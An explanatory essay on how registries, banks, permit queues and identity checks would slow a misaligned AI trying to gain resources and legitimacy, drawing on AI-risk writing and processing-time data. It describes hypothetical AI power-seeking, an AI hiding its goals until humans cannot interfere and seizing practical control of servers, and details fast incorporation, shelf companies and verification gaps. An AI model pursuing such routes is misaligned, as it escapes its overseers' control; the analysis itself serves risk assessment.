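# How Long Legal and Regulatory Processes Would Delay an AI Seeking Resources and Legitimacy

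## Why paperwork might slow an AI that thinks fast

Acquiring resources lawfully takes time. A registry must record a new company before it legally exists, a bank checks a customer before opening an account, a regulator reviews an application before granting a licence, and a court can take years to settle a dispute. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI think these waits would limit how quickly an AI system could gain power, even if it reasoned far faster than any human, because officials and business partners would still work at human speed. Others think the waits would hardly matter. If the waits did slow an AI system down, people would have more warning and more time to respond.

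### Takeover, speed and numbers

The worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A takeover is the outcome in which such a system, or a great many copies of it, can impose its will on everyone else. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, allows for two forms of it: military domination, and control gained through influence. The usual reason for expecting an attempt is that power helps with almost any goal, which is what philosophers mean when they call power "instrumentally convergent". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) divides the argument into three claims:

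- Building powerful, goal-directed AI will become possible and affordable.
- Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some of those misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.

The last claim needs more support than it often gets. As the same paper points out, the AI would have to both find power useful and care so little about the consequences that it accepted the disempowerment of humanity. Amodei thinks misalignment is a real risk but rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

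*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a scenario in which a system smarter than humans has an incentive to hide its real objective until humans can no longer interfere. Such a system would have some reason to look like an ordinary business, which would mean filing forms and waiting for answers.

Why would such a system have an advantage at all? Partly because of speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. Developers could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The speed figure comes from something fairly modest: AI systems could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. At 100 times human speed, a week spent waiting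 for a reply is equivalent to almost two years of human thinking time. (These are loose numbers. In the 2026 essay Amodei imagines 50 million such "geniuses" taking ten cognitive actions for each of ours, in a sentence that also has AI running hundreds of times faster than people.)

Projections for the number of AI systems are more extreme. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) multiplies three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, about 2.5 for spending on hardware, and about 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Over ten years, that growth would be enough to run 10 billion AI instances, more than there are people, for every one running today. The paper stresses that each factor is uncertain, and it leaves legal and regulatory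 constraints outside its scope. It therefore projects how much thinking AI systems could do, but not how much they could get done when they have to deal with landlords and licensing offices. Extra copies help with work that can be divided among them, but they do little to shorten the wait for a particular official's signature.

### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He instead uses a concept from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does not help much once the planes run out. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and what becomes the limit once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five such limits.

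- Speed of the outside world. Cells grow, hardware runs and people reply at their own pace, and many projects need steps in sequence.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- Constraints from humans. Many things are impossible to do without breaking laws, harming people or disrupting society.
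- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

People who say that law would slow an AI down have in mind the kind of limits that Amodei lists as human constraints. His examples are the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He thinks many such structures are inefficient or harmful but hard to change by acceptable means. He says nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators worked well but had much less impact than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear.

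In the same passage, Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and adds in a parenthesis that "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks". *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what happens if things go well, so much of the constraint it describes comes from the AI's own unwillingness to break the rules. An unaligned AI would be constrained only by what other people can refuse, detect or enforce. The essay does not estimate how strong that constraint would be, so the passage is not evidence that the law would slow an unaligned AI.

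Amodei's entry on the outside world applies better to a misaligned AI. It includes anything that involves communicating with people, and a misaligned AI that needs a supplier's reply has to wait for it just as an aligned one does.

He also expects other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first but less over time, because intelligence can be used to change the constraints themselves. For example, AI might help create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. He thinks some constraints will never disappear, however.

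### The case that institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more thorough argument for delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, sometimes requiring changes to organisations, norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in what models can do does not change the limits on later stages. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

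The main historical case is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who swapped in electric motors gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Each industry had to learn this by experiment. The IMF (2025) gave a similar account of steam, citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power's 19th-century gains came only after 1830.

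Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety sets a further limit where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, like game-playing programs, improved by repeatedly collecting data and learning from it, but this took over two decades because developers could safely expand testing only a little each round. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work long before an organisation trusted it with consequential decisions, and that one that took its orders too literally would fail at that stage. They acknowledge that a deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power, but treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on during development and deployment.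 This answer is weaker than the rest of the essay, because a long trial period offers less protection if the system knows it is being tested.

The speed at which organisations take up AI varies widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of physicians. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, treats the speed of adoption as one of the main points of dispute and calls the current evidence mixed. Those who expect rapid change argue that past technologies spread slowly because they could not help with their own adoption, whereas a highly capable AI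 might adapt itself to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a statutory notice period lasts just as long for a more intelligent applicant. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A few months later, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from that point. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still argued that human and organisational change will set the pace more than progress in capabilities. They also listed the prospects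 of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which the world needs better evidence.

Electrification took decades because thousands of firms had to reorganise, whereas an AI seeking resources might need only one landlord, one bank and a handful of suppliers to agree. Electrification's timeline therefore can't be used to estimate how long the AI would be delayed. As with electrification, though, the AI would have to wait for other people to act, and their pace does not depend on how fast it thinks.

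### Who controls a rented data centre

"Gaining control" can mean two different things, and estimates of delay go wrong when people confuse the two. Suppose a company leases its data centre to another company for three years, and the tenant's staff have handed the daily running of the servers to an AI system.

Both companies are legal persons. A legal person is a human or organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each company has some legal control, which is a right over an asset or organisation that courts and registries will recognise and enforce. The AI system has practical control, which is the ability to direct an asset or organisation whether or not the law recognises that ability.

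The tenant has the legal right to use the data centre for three years, as long as it pays the rent and keeps to the lease. In practice, whoever holds the passwords can use it, and for most purposes that is the AI.

The owner can evict the tenant if it breaks the lease, but usually only after notice and perhaps a court hearing. The AI has no lease, so the tenant can revoke its access at any time without giving a reason. If the AI somehow locked the tenant out first, it would keep practical control for the moment, but the tenant would still hold the lease and could ask the owner, the courts, the police and the electricity company to help get the machines back.

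Only the owner can sell the building, and a buyer would normally have to honour the lease. The tenant might be able to transfer the lease, but often only with the owner's consent. The AI can't sell anything in its own name, because a buyer would get no right that a court would enforce.

Legal control takes longer to get than practical control, but it is valuable because other people will defend it for the holder. An AI can gain practical control in seconds, and keeps it as long as nobody manages to take it away.

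An AI with undisputed legal title to a data centre would still need people to supply power, replace broken parts, process payments and buy the computing time. In most cases, these people are free to deal with someone else. Whether they cooperate depends on legitimacy, which is the belief that an organisation is proper and can be dealt with. A registry can confirm that a company owns a building, but a bank may still refuse the company as a customer. A well-regarded firm can also sell its offices and keep its legitimacy while trading from rented ones.

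*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate than from skill at scheming. Its example is Donald Trump, whose power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Authority and trust matter more for an AI than for most human organisations, because an AI without a body depends on people to carry out physical tasks. Amodei doubts that the lack of a body is much of an obstacle, because plenty of people already act on behalf of someone they have never met. That is true, but employees who follow a stranger's emailed instructions generally do so because the stranger seems to represent an organisation that they trust or that at least pays them.

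### Two separate questions

How long an AI would take to gain resources and legitimacy lawfully depends on registries, waiting periods, reviews and reputations, and there are records for much of this. An estimate has to separate the work an AI could speed up by thinking faster from the waiting it could not shorten.

Whether a misaligned AI would have to go through legal and regulatory processes depends on what it needs, what it could get through practical control alone, and how others would respond. Records of processing times do not settle this question. Holden Karnofsky and Katja Grace, who both write on AI risk, have published arguments that bear on it.

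People often confuse how long a legal process takes with whether an AI would need to go through it. Even if a banking licence takes a year or more, a takeover might not take that long, because the AI might not need a bank. Someone who objects that a misaligned AI would simply ignore the law hasn't shown how long legal processes take, and still has to explain how the AI would keep what it took. The need for legal standing can also vary between steps. The same system might need a recognised company to buy equipment but no legal standing to copy itself onto a server.

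## Breaking a legal delay into parts and calculating what speed removes

How much time a fast AI would save on a legal procedure depends on whose time the procedure takes up. The full delay is the time the applicant spends preparing to file, plus the processing time from filing a request to receiving a usable decision. This delay has up to six parts.

- Preparation. The applicant gathers documents, fills in forms and later answers the office's questions. An applicant who thinks faster does all of this faster.
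- Handling time, the part of processing time in which someone is working on the case. This depends on how fast the official works, although a clear application may save some reading.
- Queue time, when the case waits for an official or partner to reach it. The applicant's speed makes no difference here.
- Mandatory waiting period, a delay fixed by law that must pass however quickly the work is done. A law might give neighbours 30 days to object, for example.
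- Other parties' time. Landlords, insurers and other agencies reply when they get round to it.
- Track-record requirement, a rule or custom that demands months or years of past operation, accounts or performance. Nobody can build up three years of trading accounts in less than three years, though an AI might be able to buy an organisation that already has them.

Most of a legal delay is often time spent waiting in a queue. Legal Services Incorporated's *What USCIS's 2023 Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Reveals About USCIS's Extensive Delays* (2023) compares working time with waiting time for one US immigration petition, the I-526 for investors. Officials spent an average of 20.69 hours on each petition, while applicants waited 58.5 months, so the work took up about 0.2% of the working hours in the wait. A study of Cleveland's water department, *Value Stream Mapping of Information Flow in Infrastructure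 Projects*, found that projects took about 19.1 weeks from proposal to the start of construction, and that 17 of those weeks went on backlogs, waiting and other unproductive time.

### What a faster applicant saves

If only the preparation speeds up, the calculation is:

new total = preparation ÷ speed-up + everything else

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole task gains when only part of it gets faster. Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the single-processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued against expecting huge gains from running many processors side by side. About 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Even if engineers halved the housekeeping, Amdahl thought, it would limit the gain to five to seven times. (The paper has no equations. The formula came later.)

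Suppose a permit takes 62 days: 4 of preparation, 25 in the queue, 3 of handling and a 30-day mandatory waiting period. These numbers are invented. An applicant 100 times faster would prepare in 0.04 days, or just under an hour, and the new total would be 58.04 days. That saves about 4 days, or 6%. An applicant a million times faster would save less than one more hour. Here is how that compares with other changes to the same case:

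| Change | New total (days) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant works 100 times faster | 58.04 | 6% |
| Official handles this one case 100 times faster | 59.03 | 5% |
| A priority lane halves the queue | 49.5 | 20% |
| Lawmakers abolish the waiting period | 32 | 48% |

The time saved depends heavily on how much of the delay is spent writing the application and how much is spent waiting for the registry. If an application took 60 days to write and the registry replied in 2, the same hundredfold speed-up in writing would cut the total from 62 days to 2.6.

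The result also depends on whether the parts overlap. If the 30-day waiting period started on filing, the 28 days of queue and handling would fit inside it, and the total without any speedup would be 34 days. The fast applicant would still save about 4 days, or 12% of that total. Shortening the queue would save nothing, because the applicant would still have to wait 30 days. Anyone adding up the stages of a real procedure should check which of them overlap.

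The weakest assumption is that "everything else" stays the same, because a capable applicant might reduce it by sending a better application or finding a faster route.

Better applications seem to reduce delay, though the best figures are for a whole office. *Statement of John A. Squires* (2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), describes new trademark forms and fees that encouraged complete applications. The share of complete applications rose from 66% to 83%, and the average wait for a first examination fell from 6.1 months to 4.5. Squires also credited hiring, automation and staff incentives, so the drop can't all be attributed to the forms. The figures also reflect thousands of applicants improving at once. A single applicant with perfect paperwork mostly avoids extra rounds of questions but still has to wait behind earlier applicants.

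Faster routes can save more. The Patent Prosecution Highway lets applicants ask the USPTO for earlier examination if a patent office in another country has already allowed their claims. Miller Johnson's *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026) puts the average wait for a first response at 11 months, against 22 for ordinary applications. However, the applicant must first get through the other country's procedure, and the USPTO controls the wait, which previously averaged 7.5 months. Other agencies charge for priority, as US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) does with "premium processing". DHS's *Adjustment to Premium Processing Fees* (2026) raised the fees, which had ranged from $1,685 to $2,805. A well-funded AI could easily pay them, but so could most companies.

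Some procedures have a fixed window in which being early gains nothing. Employers who want to hire skilled foreign workers on the capped US H-1B visa must first register them during a period of at least 14 days. According to USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026), selection happens after the window closes, so employers don't need to register on the first day. An AI that registered as soon as the window opened would have no advantage over a person who registered a week later.

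### Why a small rise in filings can cause a long queue

The simplest model of a queue gives the average time W that a case spends in an office, including handling:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an office can handle 100 cases a day, a 10% increase in daily filings, from 90 to 99, raises the average wait W tenfold, from a tenth of a day to a full day.

This happens because cases arrive unevenly. An office with room for ten extra cases a day soon clears the backlog from a busy week, but one with room for only one is still catching up when the next busy week comes. Once arrivals reach 100 a day, the queue keeps growing and there is no stable average.

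The formula describes one official who takes cases in order, with random gaps between arrivals and random handling times. Few real agencies work this way, so the formula is better for showing how sharply waits rise near full capacity than for predicting a wait in days. In the formula, the wait depends on the number of filings but not on how fast the applicant thinks, so a surge of AI-written applications could lengthen the wait for everyone, including the AI.

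Queues can also shrink quickly. With 99 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 would cut W from a day to about an eleventh of a day. In early 2026 a USPTO team cut the time needed to process a notice of allowance, which tells an applicant that the office will grant a patent, from 25 minutes to 6. Weekly output rose from 6,000–7,000 notices to about 15,000, and the backlog almost disappeared. Faster handling can therefore save much more than the 5% in the table, which includes the benefit of speeding up one case but not the effect on the queue of speeding up all of them.

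The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Lean in Air Permitting Guide* describes a similar case. Iowa cut the average time for a standard air-quality construction permit from 62 days to 6 by removing 16 of the 23 steps, without applicants working any faster. Anyone who had treated the original wait as fixed would have overestimated the delay by a factor of ten.

The formula does not apply to offices that stay overloaded for years. In April 2026 the USPTO (2026) announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, it had issued more first responses in a fiscal year than it had received new patent applications. For such an office, dividing the number of waiting cases by the number it finishes each month gives a rough estimate of the wait. Squires reported 788,229 unexamined patent applications at the end of fiscal 2025 and about 475,000 new ones that year. If the office examined applications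 about as fast as they arrived, the backlog was about 20 months of work, which is close to the average wait of 22.2 months for a first response in February 2026.

The same division can be used to check a published time. *The planning marathon* (Tom Warth, 2026) gives figures for the Planning Inspectorate, which hears planning appeals in England. It had 9,772 open cases and decided an average of 1,599 a month, which suggests a wait of about six months, or 27 weeks. The published median was 19.1 weeks. Both numbers can be right, because a median is unaffected by how long the slowest cases take, and this one is measured only from when the inspectorate accepts an application as valid. Still, an applicant who planned on 19 weeks from filing would take a considerable risk.

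### What many applications add

An AI that can run many copies of itself could also prepare many applications at once. Suppose it files 20, each with an independent 10% chance of quick approval. The chance that none is approved quickly is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the AI has about an 88% chance of at least one quick approval, even though it has not shortened any of the procedures.

Independence means that the result of one application gives no information about the others. The applications are unlikely to be independent if they all go to the same agency, where the same officials apply the same rules and may have the same doubts. In the extreme case, all 20 succeed or fail together, depending on whether the agency has a quick route for this kind of applicant. If there is a 10% chance that it does, the chance of a quick approval is still 10%.

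Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agency distrusts this kind of applicant and approves none of its applications quickly, and that otherwise each application has a 20% chance of quick approval. Any single application still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success among 20 is now 49% instead of 88%. Sending thousands more would not raise it above 50%.

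Agencies can also change the rules so that extra applications stop helping. Several employers can register the same person for an H-1B visa, and USCIS used to select among the registrations when they exceeded the places available. For fiscal 2024, 408,891 of the 758,994 eligible registrations were for people with more than one. USCIS then began selecting people instead of registrations, so extra registrations no longer improved a person's chances. According to USCIS, the average number per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06 in a year, while the number of people hardly changed. By fiscal 2026, only 7,828 registrations were for people with more than one. Fraud investigations and a higher fee, by then $215 per registration, may have contributed to the fall.

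Filing many applications can even increase the risk, because they may all fail for the same reason. In August 2025 the USPTO terminated more than 52,000 trademark applications and registrations at once after finding misconduct by the one firm that had filed them.

Applications to agencies in different countries are closer to independent, though not completely, because the agencies may share information or all want to know who controls the company.

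### Reading published processing times

A deadline in the law is a poor guide to how long a decision takes. Planning authorities in England are supposed to decide major applications within 13 weeks. The housing ministry's *Planning applications in England* (2026) shows that in January to March 2026 they decided 91% "within 13 weeks or the agreed time", but only 19% within the statutory 13 weeks. For 77% of major decisions there was a performance agreement, which usually means that the applicant had accepted a later date. (The 19% may be slightly too low. It is almost exactly the share of decisions that had no agreement and were on time, so it seems to leave out any that had an agreement but finished within 13 weeks anyway.)

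Targets have the same problem, so an estimate of delay should use figures for what happens in practice. Northern Ireland's target for local planning applications is 15 weeks, but the Department for Infrastructure's *Northern Ireland Planning Statistics Annual 2025/26 infographic alternative text* (2026) gives an average of 19.6 weeks, and only three of the 11 councils met the target. For comparisons between countries, the World Bank's *General Methodology* for its business-environment survey separates the rules on paper from practice. It takes the rules from legal and business experts and adds surveys of firms to cover practice.

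The clock may also stop during a case. In the EPA guide, the "permit development clock" counts only the time staff actively work on a permit, and it stops while they wait for more information from the applicant. A permit with 30 days on the clock could easily take 90 calendar days. A very fast applicant would lose less time to these stops because it could reply within minutes. But its speed would not help if the delay came from somebody else's reply, or if the case had to queue again afterwards.

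Averages can hide a few very slow cases. If nine cases take 10 days each and one takes 210, the mean is 30 days and the median is 10, but neither figure shows that a case can take 210 days. The Planning Inspectorate (2026) provides much more helpful information by publishing the 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its decision times. The 90th percentile is the time within which 90% of decisions arrive.

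An average wait can also rise while conditions improve. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the mean wait for a first response on a US patent application rose from 20.5 to 22.2 months, even though the backlog had been shrinking. Squires explained that examiners were clearing the oldest cases first, so more of the cases they finished had already waited a long time. The outlook for new applicants was probably improving.

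Finally, an office's average processing time depends on whether it counts abandoned applications. Leaving them out makes the office look faster than it is if they are the slowest cases. Including them can also mislead, because a quick withdrawal lowers the average without anyone getting a decision. Northern Ireland's average includes withdrawn applications, and USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025) counts abandoned ones in its total time to a final outcome. Such applications can distort backlog figures too. According to the EPA guide, Delaware reduced its backlog of one type of air permit from 199 to 59 in three months, but the count included applications that had already been abandoned or withdrawn, so some of the reduction may have come from just clearing those out.

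## Registering a company or buying one that already exists

An AI that wanted to acquire resources lawfully would probably need to act through a legal person, such as a company with humans named as its directors and owners. In many places, registering a company takes less than a day. It usually takes much longer before the company can pay a supplier, mostly because opening a bank account is slow.

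### From a name to a bank account

Founders in most countries go through roughly the same steps.

1. Name and filing. The founder picks a name that no other company has taken and files a short document with the registry. Software can write the document in seconds.
2. Registered agent and address. The company needs an address where courts and officials can reach it. Delaware also requires an agent located in the state, and many firms sell this service by the year.
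3. Tax number. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues one online within minutes if the person responsible for the company already has a US taxpayer number. Otherwise the founder applies by fax, which takes about four business days, or by post, which takes about four weeks.
4. Identity and ownership checks. The registry, the agent and the bank may each want to know who the directors are. They may also ask for the beneficial owner, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register.
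5. Bank account. The bank repeats the identity checks, asks what the company will do and where its money comes from, and decides whether it wants the customer.

These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, because the bank asks for the registration and the tax number. No single office handles all of them. Rho's *Delaware Division of Corporations* (2026), a guide for founders, notes that Delaware's registry records filings but does not obtain the federal tax number.

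The IRS also issues only one tax number per responsible person per day. An AI could draft papers for a thousand companies in an afternoon, but one person would need almost three years to get tax numbers for them all.

### Registration times and fees

According to Delaware House Democrats' *Harris Introduces Legislation to Modernize Delaware’s Corporate Fee Structure* (2026), Delaware is the legal home of more than 2 million business entities and over 66% of the Fortune 500, and their taxes and fees supply about 37% of the state's revenue. This revenue gives the state a good reason to register companies quickly.

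It also sells speed openly. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Fee Schedule* (2026), revised in August, lists $109 as the basic fee for a corporation and $110 for a limited liability company (LLC). Faster service costs extra:

| Service for a new company | Extra fee | Delaware must receive the filing by |
|---|---|---|
| Next business day | $50 | 7 pm |
| Same day | $100 | 2 pm |
| Two hours | $500 | 7 pm |
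| One hour | $1,000 | 9 pm |

The deadlines come from the Delaware Division of Corporations, which warns that errors can delay a request. An AI could therefore have a Delaware corporation within an hour for $1,109, plus the agent's fee.

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 400*, approved in May 2026, lets the state charge up to $2,500 for one-hour service and up to $10,000 for some filings completed within 30 minutes. But the August fee schedule kept the one-hour fee at $1,000, and some agents have listed a 30-minute service at $1,500.

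The filing agent Capitol Services reported in an undated notice, *Delaware Delays*, that routine filings, which carry no extra fee for faster service, were over a month behind. For an applicant willing to spend $1,000, an estimate based on the routine queue would be too long by a factor of several hundred. Even the $50 service would remove nearly all of the wait.

Since February 2026, Companies House, the UK's national company registry, has charged £100 to register a company online, £124 on paper and £156 for same-day registration through approved software. It usually registers a company within 24 hours of an online application.

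Singapore is faster still. In 2025, its registry usually approved an application within about 15 minutes of payment, though it could take two weeks to two months if another agency had to approve the name or business. Registration cost S$315, including S$15 for the name. A Singapore company needs at least one director who lives there, and foreigners without a Singaporean digital identity have to file through a licensed agent.

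Estonia charged €265 to register a company online in 2025 and could complete the registration by the next working day. Foreigners can apply from abroad through its e-Residency programme, which issues a digital identity card. The background check for the card can take about a month, much longer than the registration itself, and the applicant has to collect the card in person.

Some registries are far slower. Registering a company in Venezuela took 230 calendar days in 2019, according to the World Bank's last comparable figures. That figure is seven years old, but it is still a reason not to treat an hour in Delaware as typical. An AI could choose where to register, however, and would need a company in a slow country only if it wanted something there, such as land or a local licence.

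### A European company in 48 hours?

The European Union may add another fast option, "EU Inc", which would let founders register a company under one set of rules instead of choosing among 27 national company laws. In January 2026, members of the European Parliament voted 492 to 144 for recommendations that included fully digital registration within 48 hours and minimum capital of one euro, according to the Parliament's *EU competitiveness*. The European Commission published its proposal in March.

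According to Agence Europe, the 48-hour limit would apply only to founders who use the standard application form and the EU's templates for the company's articles. The 48 hours would include a preventive check by the authorities, and registration would cost at most €100. Founders who wanted unusual articles might have to wait longer.

National governments adopted their negotiating position on EU Inc on 23 October. According to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026), they kept the two-day limit and the €100 maximum but dropped the central register, which supporters considered essential. Founders might still have to deal with separate national systems.

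Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported a few days later that obstacles made adoption by the end of the year difficult. Parliament had provisionally scheduled a plenary session on the proposal for 12 November. Neither *Plenary round-up* (2026), from Parliament's research service (EPRS), nor the EPRS summary of the later November session mentions a vote, though both summaries name only some of the votes. For now, anyone who needs a company this year can't use EU Inc.

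EESC's *EU Inc*, the opinion of an EU advisory committee, notes that a company formed under the proposal could have its registered office in one country and its main business in another. The committee wants effective safeguards against fraud and money laundering. These could add time either to the 48 hours or to the bank's checks afterwards, depending on who carries them out.

### How economists came to time this

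In 1983 the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto and his institute set up a small garment workshop on the outskirts of Lima to measure the paperwork a new business faced. A team of students, supervised by a lawyer, applied for every permit the workshop needed. The team spent 289 days on 11 requirements. Officials asked for bribes ten times, and the students paid twice because they could find no other way to continue. In *The Other Path* (1986), de Soto put the total cost, including lost earnings, at $1,231, over 30 times the monthly minimum wage.

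This was one workshop in one city, so it could not show whether Peru was unusual. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2002) counted the official procedures, time and fees needed to start a standard firm in 85 countries in 1999. The average was about 10 procedures and 47 business days. Canada required two procedures and two days, while Italy required 16 procedures and at least 62 days. The paper also found that countries with heavier regulation had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products.

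The World Bank turned the method into *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking that governments competed to climb. According to the definition reproduced by Our World in Data, the Bank counted the calendar days needed to complete the procedures to operate legally, usually for a limited liability company in the country's largest city. If a founder could pay for faster service, the Bank used the fastest procedure, whatever the cost. It also assumed that the founder knew exactly what to do and wasted no time.

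Those assumptions made the figures too optimistic for ordinary founders, but they suit a well-funded AI. The Bank had already removed most of the time that a faster or better-informed applicant could save, so if its figure for a country was 20 days, an AI should have expected to wait nearly that long. However, a company can get legal permission to operate well before a bank agrees to open an account for it, so the 20 days would often leave out the longest wait.

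The world average fell from roughly 50 days in 2003 to about 20 in 2019, which suggests that governments can remove much of this delay when they want to. The ranking also gave them an incentive to bring their figures down. In September 2021 the Bank ended *Doing Business* after investigations found irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. An outside law firm found that senior Bank leaders had pressured staff over China's position. The scandal is a reason to distrust those countries' figures, but it doesn't show that the worldwide fall was invented.

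The World Bank replaced *Doing Business* with Business Ready (B-READY). *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 economies and ten topics, including business entry, and draws on almost 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms, with data as of September 2024. It presents results mainly as scores, and finds that economies are on average only about 60% of the way to a favourable business environment.

That finding doesn't help much in estimating a delay, because the entry score combines the quality of the rules, the public services, and the time and cost of registration. A score of 60 can't be converted into days. The number of days for a particular country is in the detailed data that the Bank publishes separately. The next edition, due by the end of 2026, should cover more than 160 economies.

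### Who has to prove who they are

Fast registration used to mean that hardly anyone checked the founders. The best-known evidence is *Global Shell Games*, a field experiment that Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman first reported in 2012. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the supposed customer between people in low-risk countries and people whose background suggested corruption or the financing of terrorism.

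International standards said firms that set up companies should identify their customers. Of the replies the researchers received, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

The percentages are shares of replies, so they exclude firms that ignored the email, perhaps because it looked suspicious. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, and some firms might have asked for documents later. Even so, the experiment showed that official rules were a poor guide to what company-formation firms did. The 48% is not a good estimate for 2026, because the rules have changed a great deal since then, becoming stricter in some ways and looser in others.

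The UK has tightened its checks on companies. *Companies House fees*, by the company-formation agent Rapid Formations, says that since March 2024 the registry has had powers to query suspicious filings, reject inaccurate ones and remove false information more efficiently. Before that, it mostly recorded what people sent. From 18 November 2025, new directors must also verify their identity, according to *Companies House doubles filing fee for incorporation*. They can do this directly with the government or through a firm authorised by Companies House. Existing directors had about a year to do the same.

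Online verification may take only minutes for a person with a suitable passport, so the rule adds little delay to an honest application. But it does mean that an AI would need a real, identifiable human who is willing to be a director, even though it could fill in the rest of the form by itself.

The United States has instead loosened its rules on disclosing who owns a company. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from January 2024 most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. In March 2025 the agency exempted all companies formed in the United States. Now only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must report, and they generally have 30 days to do so. The Treasury made this change by rule and the Act still stands, so the Treasury could reverse the exemption by another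 rule.

Delaware doesn't ask who the beneficial owner is when someone forms a company. Much of the checking therefore falls to banks, which must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, as well as one person who controls it.

### Why the bank takes longest

A registry mainly checks whether a filing meets the rules, and if it does, the founder is entitled to a company. A bank, however, can refuse a customer it doesn't want. It also has more to lose from a mistake, because regulators can fine it for handling criminal money, and it may earn very little from a small new customer.

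Banks' approval times for new business customers vary so widely that a single average is misleading. Online business banks often approve a simple, locally owned company within days. A company with foreign owners, several layers of ownership or an unusual business can wait weeks or months and may then be refused. Thomson Reuters surveyed financial institutions in 2017 and found that taking on a new client took 26 days on average, up from 24 the year before. That survey is old, and many of the clients were larger than a newly formed company, so 26 days is at best a rough middle figure.

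A fast applicant could answer the bank's questions immediately, but the bank's staff would still have to review anything its software flagged. Applying to ten banks at once would help less than it seems, because many consult similar databases and have the same worries about new companies with no obvious business.

### Buying a company off the shelf

Some firms register companies, leave them unused and sell them later as "shelf companies", with registration dates that may be years in the past. Shelf companies were more useful when registration took weeks, because they saved buyers the wait. Now that registration can take an hour, their main remaining advantage is the older registration date.

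Advertised prices typically range from a few hundred dollars for a company registered within the past year to several thousand for one that is at least ten years old. The seller may include a tax number or a certificate confirming that the company has paid its fees. The buyer does not get trading accounts, customers, a credit history or a reputation, because the company has never traded. The purchase does not secure a bank's approval either. Even if the company already has an account, the bank will normally want to identify the new owners and may close the account if it finds them unacceptable.

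A dormant company's registration date alone can satisfy a few rules, such as a supplier's policy of dealing only with companies registered for at least two years. It is much less likely to satisfy someone who wants evidence of reliability, which is usually why people care about a company's age. A lender who asks for three years of accounts will see that the company did not trade during that time. In the UK, anyone can look up the company's filing history for free and find dormant accounts followed by a complete change of directors.

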